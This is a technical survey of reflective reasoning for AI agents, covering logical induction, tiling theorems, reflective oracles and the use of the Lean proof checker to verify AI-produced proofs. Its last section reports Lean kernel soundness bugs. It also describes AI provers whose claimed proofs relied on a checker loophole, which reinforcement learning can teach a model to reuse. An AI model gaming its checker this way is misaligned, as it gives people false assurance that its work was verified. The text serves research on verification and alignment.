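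The agent cannot also be certain that its probabilities obey this scheme. Let G′ be equivalent to "P(G′) < 1". If P(G′) were below 1, the scheme would make the agent certain of G′, so P(G′) must be 1. The agent is therefore certain of G′, which states that P(G′) is below 1. If it were also certain of the scheme and of the laws of probability, it could repeat this argument and become certain that P(G′) is 1, which contradicts G′. So the agent's beliefs about itself are accurate, but it cannot be sure of this in general. Agents that rely on proof are in a similar position. The theorem gives no practical way to compute the probabilities.

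### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as a proof search turns up more theorems. A program can compute these probabilities, though very slowly. One can treat the agent's probability for φ as the market price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

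For example, suppose a slow program provably prints 0, 1 or 2 on each input. One share in each of the three outcomes is then worth exactly $1 in total. If the prices kept adding up to less than $1 by some fixed margin, a trader could buy all three shares each time and make unlimited profits. A logical inductor therefore learns to make the three probabilities add up to about 1, usually long before it can determine which outcome is right.

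Its self-trust theorem concerns any sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂, ... that a program can list efficiently. On day n, the agent does not yet know what probability it will give φₙ on some later day. The theorem states that, on the supposition that this later probability will exceed p, the agent's present probability for φₙ is at least about p. More exactly:

E(φₙ × I) ≳ p × E(I)

Here E is the agent's expectation on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. I measures whether the later probability exceeds p. It is 0 up to p, rises gradually to 1 over a short interval above p, and stays there. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

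*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which covers the same result, gives the present agent only "limited-precision access" to its later beliefs. A sharp cut-off at p would fail for a sentence equivalent to "my later probability for this sentence is at most p". If the later probability were above p, the sentence would be false, so trusting that probability would be a mistake. With a gradual cut-off, such a sentence does little harm, because its later probability stays so close to p that I is almost 0.

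This goes further than the results for agents that rely on proof, because the agent trusts conclusions its later self draws from experience as well as those it proves. But the guarantee holds only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its probabilities on the 23rd day are set to zero. The same is true for any finite number of days, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a decision on a particular day.

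A logical inductor does not become certain that its own theory is consistent, either. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's probability approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1. Con(PA) is such a sentence when the theory is PA. According to a discussion of *probabilistic tiling preliminary attempt*, a similar property, conditional trust in future beliefs, should hold for statements that the agent will eventually see proved or refuted, but may fail for others.

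The theorem also covers only the beliefs of later stages of a single process, not actions or separately designed successors. Sam Eisenstat proved a restricted result about actions. Under certain assumptions about how its expectations settle down, a logical inductor eventually expects its own choices to do at least as well as those of any efficient rule, but only over a fixed number of steps.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

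In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to modify itself. Such an agent rates each possible outcome with a number and chooses the action with the highest average rating, weighted by probability. They say it trusts another agent if it would not prefer to modify that agent. It only has to expect that interfering would not improve matters, and does not need a proof of safety.

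The two most popular decision theories, causal and evidential decision theory, do not tile. Demski and colleagues illustrate why with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Under either theory, an agent that already knows the coin landed heads will refuse, since paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying on heads gains $45 on average, so the agent would want to rewrite itself to pay. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action that the agent would have committed to in advance.

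In one version of the theory, UDT 1.1, the agent uses a single calculation to choose a policy, which specifies a response to every possible observation. If the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, as Demski and colleagues assume, it has no reason to modify itself, because an unmodified policy with the same behaviour would do equally well. They find this unsatisfying because no realistic agent can work out all its responses in advance, and an agent that did would never have to trust its later self.

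An earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time and may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a green or a red button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on one occasion, it does better to press red on the other. It might then want to change itself into a UDT 1.1 agent, so any theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases. One way is to assume that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy will also look at least as good to the agent. The theorem is then easy to prove, but Demski and colleagues admit that it follows almost directly from the assumption that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

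Their main theorem gives the agent more reasoning to do. Suppose an action m would modify the agent so that it later responds to some observation with a. The proof compares m with the best ordinary action, meaning the best one that modifies nothing:

1. Taking m is worth the same as pretending to take it and later choosing a anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and a response later.
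3. The agent can expect to do at least as well by leaving the later response to a search for the best combination, even without knowing what the search will choose.
4. The later agent, which considers only its own response, will choose the same response as that search.
5. The agent knows that its later self will choose this way, so the value in line 3 is simply the expected value of the best ordinary action now.

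Lines 1, 3, 4 and 5 are assumptions, apart from the arithmetic that connects them. The theorem also requires that a modification change only one response and trigger no further modifications.

The assumption in line 3, which Demski and colleagues call faith in joint argmax, is the most demanding. The agent must not underestimate the value of the best choice even when it does not know which choice is best. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

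The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations. Demski and colleagues would like to base these on logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and UDT judges every action by the agent's earliest beliefs. They suggest further conditions that might solve the problem but don't prove that these are enough.

Even without these difficulties, the theorem would show only that an agent keeps its way of making decisions. An agent with a harmful goal would have no reason to modify itself either, so the theorem helps with safety only if the agent is already safe.

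### Learning to trust a later choice

Demski's 2025 sequel, *Communication & Trust*, grew out of Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of a UDT agent could communicate with each other, according to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025). The earlier paper treated self-modifications as special actions that always work as intended. In the sequel, any action may disrupt the agent's later reasoning, and the agent estimates the probability that it will.

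*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the assumption in line 3. It first shows that if the agent underestimates the later choice by at most ε, then modifying itself will look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε.

The paper then considers an agent that faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the results. It keeps testing strategies and follows those that yield the rewards predicted for them. Under further assumptions, its average error over all rounds tends to zero, and so does the average advantage it sees in modifying itself. The agent therefore no longer has to know the value of its best choice from the start.

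One further assumption is that the agent's choice in one situation is statistically independent of its choice in the other. The paper offers two ways to avoid this assumption. The agent can settle for the best option within a restricted class, which may exclude the best option overall. Or it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary action and later response infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It does not have to modify itself to do this, because pretending to take a self-modifying action and then giving the same later response is worth just as much. But the rewards have to remain stable, and the agent has to survive its experiments, which may include disastrous actions.

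A guarantee about averages is also weak protection against permanent changes. The agent could overrate self-modification in round 1,000, in round 1,000,000 and on ever rarer occasions after that, while the average still fell to zero. An irreversible modification on any one of those occasions could remove a safeguard. The theorem also covers only modifications to a single response within one learning process. Extending it to a successor that learns separately and forms its own estimates remains an open problem, and that case is closer to the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff began with.

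## Reflective oracles: predicting machines that use the same oracle

The agents in the previous section needed to form expectations about successors that reason as well as they do. Two programs that try to predict each other face a similar difficulty. A reflective oracle can help because it answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle, and it avoids contradiction by answering some of these questions at random.

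### Matching Pennies between programs

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider what happens when both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power that know each other's source code. Suppose each can predict the other. If the first is going to play heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But the first predicts that too and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that it plays tails leads to a similar contradiction, so the players can't both predict correctly.

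A player could try to predict its opponent by running the opponent's code, but if both players do this, neither ever finishes. Giving both players a halting oracle does not solve the problem, because no machine with a halting oracle can predict every other machine that has one.

Game theory normally resolves this by letting the players randomise. If each plays heads with probability 1/2, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Such a combination of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium. But the theory starts from a list of players, separate from the rest of the world. A program that models its surroundings has no such list, and the other players are programs in its environment.

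### The two conditions

The machines in this setting can flip coins and consult an oracle O, and they return 0 or 1. A question to the oracle consists of a machine M and a fraction p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult O. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every p and every M that halts with probability 1:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O answers yes.
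- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O answers no.

If the probability is exactly p, O may answer yes, answer no, or choose at random. Each question has a fixed probability of getting the answer yes, and repeated answers are independent.

The obvious problem is a liar machine, which queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

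- If x is less than 1/2, then 1 − x is greater than 1/2, so the oracle must always answer yes. That makes x equal to 1, a contradiction.
- If x is greater than 1/2, then 1 − x is less than 1/2, so the oracle must always answer no. That makes x equal to 0, again a contradiction.
- If x is 1/2, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the conditions allow any answer.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers yes to this question with probability 1/2. If the threshold is 1/3 instead, the same reasoning gives a yes with probability 2/3.

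The paradox does not return if the machine asks more often. Suppose the liar asks its question 1,001 times and returns the opposite of the majority answer. With x = 1/2, a majority for yes is as likely as a majority for no, so the machine still returns 1 exactly half the time. Any finite number of calls gives only a random sample of the oracle's answers. The machine's probability of returning 1 therefore changes continuously with x, so it cannot move from one side of the threshold to the other without equaling it at some x.

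### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof treats the conditions as a rule for correcting guesses. A guess lists a probability of yes for every question and a probability of returning 1 for every machine, including machines partway through a run. The rule then works as follows:

1. For each question about M and p, compare the probability listed for M with p. If it is higher, the new probability of yes is 1. If it is lower, the new probability is 0. If the two are equal, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed.
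2. For each machine, look at its next step. After an ordinary step, the machine gets the probability listed for the state it moves to. For a coin flip, it gets the average of the two possible next states, weighted by their chances. An oracle call works like a coin flip that uses the listed probability of yes.

If the rule allows a guess to stay unchanged, that guess describes a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues show that such a guess exists with an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem requires the allowed corrections to change without gaps as the guess changes.

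The liar machine shows why the oracle needs freedom at the threshold. The corrected value of x is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above it. If the rule allowed only 0 or 1 at x = 1/2, no x would equal its own corrected value. Because the rule allows any value from 0 to 1 there, 1/2 can be its own corrected value.

A more elementary proof works for a finite list of questions, as long as the machines call the oracle only on questions from the list and only a limited number of times. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the list into a game with one main player for each question, whose probability of choosing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering yes. A variant of Matching Pennies forces additional players to copy the main players' probabilities, which supplies independent answers to repeated calls. With n questions and at most B calls per machine, the game has n(2B + 1) players,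 so the simple liar needs three. Any method for finding the game's Nash equilibria will also find the oracle's answers.

### Choosing an action with one question

Suppose an agent can take action 0 or action 1 and has a program that simulates the outcome of each. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. The agent cannot just run the simulation many times and take an average, because the simulated world may contain other agents that are simulating it. Instead, it writes down a machine E that simulates each action once and then returns 1 with probability

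(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2

The probability that E returns 1, averaged over all runs, exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

For example, let action 0 pay $20, with utility 1, and action 1 pay $15, with utility 0.75. E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. With more than two actions, the agent compares them in pairs and keeps the better one each time.

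The agent never runs E. It makes one call to the oracle and stops, so another agent can safely include it in a simulation.

In Matching Pennies, let heads be action 1, and let a win have utility 1 and a loss utility 0. Suppose the first player plays heads with probability a and the second with probability b. For the first player, heads wins with probability b and tails with probability 1 − b, so its machine returns 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b. The same calculation for the second player gives 1 − a. The oracle's two conditions then require the following:

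- If b is greater than 1/2, a is 1. If b is less than 1/2, a is 0.
- If a is less than 1/2, b is 1. If a is greater than 1/2, b is 0.

If b were greater than 1/2, a would be 1, which would make b equal to 0. If b were less than 1/2, a would be 0, which would make b equal to 1. So b is 1/2, and by similar reasoning a is 1/2 too. Each program plays the equilibrium strategy without an instruction to randomise, because the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

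Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in games with any number of players and two actions each, the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its conditions on the questions the agents ask. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it.

A Nash equilibrium can be a poor outcome for everyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The agents described here compare their own actions while holding the other program's behaviour fixed, so the oracle's answers must lead both to defect, even if they are identical programs. Two FairBots cooperate because each makes its cooperation depend on a proof about its opponent.

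### The grain of truth problem

So far each agent has known the other's code. Usually an agent has to learn how others behave by watching them. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeatedly play a known game, start with probabilities for each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and always act optimally given their beliefs. They showed that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

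This requirement is hard to meet because the players' strategies depend on their beliefs. The class of strategies must contain a best response to a player's uncertainty about which strategy in the class the opponent is using. A small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma consists of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, one of them is a best response. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move.

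Adding the missing best response to the class does not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the larger class changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best response, which may now be missing from the class. The class of all computable strategies has the same defect. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI assigns some probability to every computable environment, and more to those with shorter programs, and maximises its expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it does not consider environments that contain a second AIXI.

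Leike and colleagues solve the problem by replacing computable environments with those that a machine can compute using one fixed reflective oracle. Some of these machines may never halt, and no program can identify them all, so the second condition now requires the oracle to answer no if M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. The oracle may assign any remaining probability, from runs that never end, to 0 or 1 in any way. Every machine then yields a complete set of predictions, which another machine can find by querying the oracle with different values of p.

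One machine with the oracle can average the predictions of all the others and update the weights as evidence arrives, so the average belongs to the class. So does a best response to it. An agent can calculate the long-run value of each action to any precision, but this can't establish that two values are exactly equal. One question to the oracle settles the choice even when they are equal. The result is a version of AIXI, often called reflective AIXI, that can consider environments containing other agents like itself.

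### Learning in unknown games

A grain of truth is not enough if the players do not know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example with repeated Matching Pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing its strategy, but each is almost certain that any change would bring zero reward forever, so given its beliefs it has good reason never to try. Both give some probability to the truth, but they never gather the evidence that would correct their beliefs.

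Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks one hypothesis about its environment at random, according to its current probabilities, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this, the probability that any given agent is within a small margin of its best response tends to 1. This holds in every computable multi-agent environment, even if the agents do not initially know that the others exist.

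The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. *attacking the grain of truth problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, notes that Thompson sampling sacrifices many planning horizons to experiments before it converges. If acting on one of the hypotheses means doing something irreversible, even one trial may cause lasting harm.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues study Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, which they say the 2016 paper did not fully treat, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). They construct a suitable prior over strategies and prove that Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium without artificial exploration. They also extend the results for unknown games, which need not have repeated rounds, to players with more than two actions.

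This had seemed impossible because John Nachbar had shown that several natural requirements on a class of strategies conflict. One requirement is that every randomising strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only chooses moves that the randomising strategy makes with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class does not meet this requirement, because it contains a strategy that uses the oracle in round t to do the opposite of what machine number t would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class has some number t, so in round t it makes a move that the oracle-using strategy never makes in that round.

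Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection. A rational player of Matching Pennies randomises only if heads and tails look exactly equally good, and tiny random changes to the payoffs make the probability of an exact tie zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can produce the tie. Its predictions for machines that never halt can be chosen to shift the players' beliefs until both actions have exactly the same value. This answers the objection, but the equilibrium then depends on an adjustment that ordinary learners, who form their beliefs separately, have no reason to expect.

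### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own strategy as well as its environment. It predicts its later actions from its past behaviour and chooses the next action that looks best if those predictions hold, rather than searching through all its possible plans. The published results about Self-AIXI assumed that its actual strategy was among those it considered possible, but gave no class of strategies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle are such a class.

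An agent that predicts itself correctly can still act badly. Meulemans and colleagues construct an environment and a prior for which Self-AIXI never approaches its best response, even though the prior gives the truth a positive probability. The construction uses the same kind of dogmatic belief as the Matching Pennies example, and it works against any agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Catt and colleagues had expected such failures only for exotic classes of hypotheses.

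Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative to reflective oracles, the reflective universal inductor. It is a single predictor that averages over all machines of a certain kind, typically giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Its oracle answers only questions about this predictor, such as whether it assigns a probability greater than p to the next bit being 1. The machines in the average may consult that oracle, so the predictor makes predictions about worlds that contain its own users. Another fixed-point argument shows that such a predictor exists.

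The inductor gives no weight to runs that never produce an output, so its predictions do not depend on arbitrary choices about those runs. But every agent has to use the same prior, whereas a reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. The machines can also make only a limited number of oracle calls per output bit. This limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, but an agent can look further ahead and calculate more precisely over time.

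The agents in this framework predict their own actions and the rest of the world together, so an action can be evidence about what other agents will do. An agent that meets an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma can reason that if it cooperates, the copy will too, and therefore cooperate. In the same situation, the agents built on reflective oracles in 2015 would both defect. Agents that predict each other consistently can therefore reach either outcome, depending on how they evaluate their actions.

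### What a reflective oracle costs

More than one oracle can satisfy the two conditions. Consider a game in which both players win if they choose the same side of a coin and lose otherwise. One reflective oracle makes both play heads, another makes both play tails, and a third makes each play heads half the time. If one player uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, they never match, because each player's oracle is right about machines that consult it, but the opponent consults the other oracle.

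All the results about several agents therefore assume a shared oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is most natural for an agent that uses one oracle to predict itself. The reflective universal inductor does not avoid the problem, because Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether the conditions on it have a unique solution, even when the prior is fixed.

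Computing a reflective oracle is also impractical. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit computable, by a search that anyone could in principle program:

1. List all possible questions. At stage k, consider tables that assign each of the first k questions a probability of yes, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
2. Run the machines in those questions for k steps, taking the oracle's answers from the table. Reject the table if the results already violate the conditions.
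3. Extend a surviving table to stage k + 1. If no extension survives, go back and try another table.

Each stage has finitely many tables (more than 10³⁰ for the first ten questions), and because a reflective oracle exists, the search can continue forever. Each stage's table therefore changes only finitely often, and the final tables converge to a reflective oracle. As with any limit computation, there is no signal when an entry has stopped changing.

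An oracle of this kind cannot decide the halting problem. If it could, then by the limit lemma a machine that consults it could calculate the oracle's probability of answering yes to a question about that same machine, and then do the opposite without any randomness, which would bring back the liar paradox. Other reflective oracles can decide the halting problem, because the definition leaves some of their answers open. For a machine that runs forever on every input, the conditions allow any answer, so an oracle's answers for different inputs could list which programs halt.

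A single yes at threshold p shows only that the probability is at least p, since the oracle may also say yes when it is exactly p. A player in Matching Pennies can ask whether its opponent plays heads with probability greater than 0.49, and then greater than 0.51. The oracle answers yes and then no, so the player learns that the probability is close to 1/2. But the player can't learn from questions about probabilities which side the opponent will choose this time.

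### Prediction without a proof of soundness

A reflective oracle lets an agent evaluate a successor that is as capable as itself and uses the same oracle. The agent simulates a world that contains the successor and uses the oracle to compare its expected utility with that of the alternatives. The agent doesn't need to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise, and each successor doesn't have to be weaker than the last.

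But the oracle predicts what machines output, and those outputs may be false. If a successor is going to announce that some sentence A is a theorem, the oracle can predict the announcement without showing that A is true. The oracle may also fail to settle whether PA is consistent. Let C be a machine that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and returns 1 if it finds one. If PA is inconsistent, every reflective oracle answers yes when asked whether C returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If PA is consistent, C runs forever and the oracle may answer yes or no. A no would therefore show that PA is consistent, but a yes would leave the question open.

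The agent also has to assume that its oracle meets the conditions. A proof that such oracles exist does not show that the agent's own oracle is one of them, and the agent's world model could be wrong even if the oracle is not. As with the probabilistic treatment of truth, an agent can have accurate beliefs about itself without having a proof that they are accurate.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to agents that are part of their environment, partly because it is limit computable, so an algorithm can approximate it and be stopped at any time. They think its serious limitation is that it assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the model treats an agent that repeatedly improves itself. An agent with unlimited computing power has no reason to rewrite itself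 to think faster or to reach conclusions that would otherwise take too much computation, as a real system might.

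## Proof checkers as an outside test of an AI's reasoning

A reflective oracle cannot show that a theorem announced by a successor is true, but if the successor also supplies a formal proof, an ordinary program can check the proof. That program can be much simpler than the successor, even when the proof was very hard to find.

Proof assistants separate finding a proof from checking it. A searcher, which may be a person, a conventional program or an AI model, looks for a proof and is free to guess and make mistakes. It must then produce a proof object, a complete proof in a formal language, which a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel of Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, as having "the minimum amount of machinery" for building and checking expressions in Lean's logic.

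### A short proof in Lean

In most programming languages, a type describes the kind of value an expression has, such as a number or a list. *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains that in Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and its values are its proofs. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's kernel checks a proof by checking that its type is the statement being proved.

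Take the statement that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean defines addition by two rules, m + 0 = m and m + (k + 1) = (m + k) + 1. The first rule gives n + 0 = n immediately, but 0 + n = n requires induction:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

The first line contains the statement. The other lines are tactics, commands that tell Lean how to build the proof object. Lean processes them as follows:

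1. It translates the statement into a type in its core language.
2. The induction tactic splits the task into two cases, n = 0 and n = k + 1. In the second case, `ih` stands for a proof that 0 + k = k.
3. For n = 0, `rfl` claims that both sides compute to the same value. For n = k + 1, the last line adds 1 to both sides of 0 + k = k.
4. Lean combines the two cases into one proof object and passes it to the kernel.
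5. The kernel works out the type of each part. In the first case, it computes 0 + 0 and gets 0. In the second, the proof object establishes (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1, while the statement requires 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. By the second rule for addition, these are the same.
6. The type of the whole object matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it.

If an AI tried to prove the theorem with `rfl` alone, Lean would reject the attempt. Neither rule applies to 0 + n while n is unknown, so the two sides do not compute to the same value.

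The kernel checks only the proof object, not the tactics that produced it. The Lean Language Reference says that bugs in tactics therefore "do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole". The same is true of mistakes by an AI that writes the tactics. A weaker model will fail more often, but any proof of its that the kernel accepts is as sound as one from any other source.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

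AI has greatly increased the amount of mathematics that people can check this way. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The formal proof is 13 million lines of Lean.

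Nobody could read all of that closely. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, describes how its author, an outside expert, tried to compile the code instead after Anthropic asked for a look at it. The author used a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete files, but the computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claims about the work until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

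Using a checker this way requires only explicit reflection, the step from "this text is a proof of F" to F. Nobody has to assume in advance that everything the AI proves is true. The conclusion is as reliable as the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement, even if the AI is unreliable.

### Axioms that the checker cannot judge

A checked proof establishes only what follows from Lean's logic and any added axioms. The logic is strong enough to prove PA consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) determined the logic's exact strength for statements about numbers and sets of numbers. Lean proves such a statement if and only if ZFC can prove it with additional axioms for infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, a kind of large cardinal. One can read these as separate axioms stating that at least one such cardinal exists, that at least two exist, and so on. Any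 single proof uses only finitely many of them.

Suppose an AI proposes a single stronger axiom, that for every n there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Together with ZFC, this implies that Lean's logic is consistent, a statement Lean cannot prove if it is true. Another AI might propose the axiom that Lean's logic is inconsistent. If Lean is in fact consistent, adding this false axiom does not lead to a contradiction, just as adding "PA is inconsistent" to PA does not. The kernel can check proofs from both axioms, but it cannot determine which is true. It can rule out an axiom only if someone derives a contradiction from it.

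Lean can at least show that a proof depends on such an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Three built-in axioms are standard. Any other entry means that the proof is incomplete, that it relies on a computation outside the kernel, or that someone has added an axiom. Deciding whether to believe an added axiom takes human judgment or arguments that the kernel does not check.

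### Verifying the kernel

Trust in a checked proof depends on the kernel, so one might want to verify the kernel too. John Harrison attempted this in 2006 for HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel is only about 400 lines long. He used HOL Light itself to prove that a detailed model of its core could not derive a contradiction.

By Gödel's second theorem, HOL Light cannot prove its own full logic consistent if that logic is consistent, so Harrison used two workarounds. He first removed the axiom that there is an infinite set and proved the weakened system consistent in ordinary HOL Light. He then proved the full logic consistent in a version of HOL Light strengthened with an axiom that a very large set exists. The proofs covered neither the rules for introducing definitions nor the program code. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, recommends HOL Light to anyone whose main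 concern is soundness, or Candle, a verified version he calls "the ultimate".

Mario Carneiro began a similar project for Lean. Lean4Lean is a separate kernel written in Lean, so one can prove theorems about it in Lean. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) reported that the kernel could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and was 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel.

Verifying the checker was harder. Carneiro had earlier shown that the logic of Lean 3 is consistent if ZFC is consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, but Lean 4 added features that this proof did not directly cover. While formalising the theory, Carneiro also found an error in one of the earlier technical lemmas, so the claim that an expression has essentially only one type became a conjecture instead of a theorem. The consistency result still held because another proof avoided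 the lemma, but proving that the checker works correctly requires the conjecture in some form.

The published version of Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2026) proves parts of the kernel correct, and the work uncovered a soundness bug, which the developers fixed. In August 2026 the consistency proof still did not cover inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to construct their elements. For example, a natural number is either zero or the next number after another natural number. The most notorious kernel bug of that summer was in Lean's handling of inductive types.

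### False proofs that the kernel accepted

In 2026 an AI-assisted search found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, a proof assistant whose logic resembles Lean's, and none in Lean's official kernel. A proof of falsehood is the worst kind of failure, because every other statement follows from it. The search had missed bugs of this kind in Lean's kernel, and other people soon found several.

Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a bug in Lean that could get a bad proof accepted, and a new release fixed it on July 22. According to the notes for *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), exploiting the bug required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

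The next bug attracted more attention. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of inductive definition. The mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of falsehood and reported the bug, and Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour.

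This bug also defeated comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs, when comparator used only the official kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers search for more bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and one possible further case. Two of the five could affect comparator. Eleven days later, *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) fixed more bugs, including a memory error that an attacker could have extended into a proof of falsehood.

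Ordinary users were unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug by accident, because Lean's usual interface would have caught the faulty definition. To exploit the bug, someone had to send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested blocking that route, but de Moura called this misguided, since an attacker could still write the compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from. An advantage of storing proof objects is that anyone can recheck them with a corrected kernel.

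Bugs outside the kernel can mislead users too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in earlier versions of Lean that let a tactic report success when the theorem had not passed the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Such models are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a model that finds a loophole by chance can learn to use it again. A participant in Jason Rute's discussion *A better Lean checker* (2025) remarked that the proof checker in effect defines the reward.

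### Using several kernels

A second kernel, written separately, may reject a false proof that the first accepts. The main independent kernel for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But when people first tried nanoda on the false Collatz disproof, they used a week-old version, and it accepted the disproof too.

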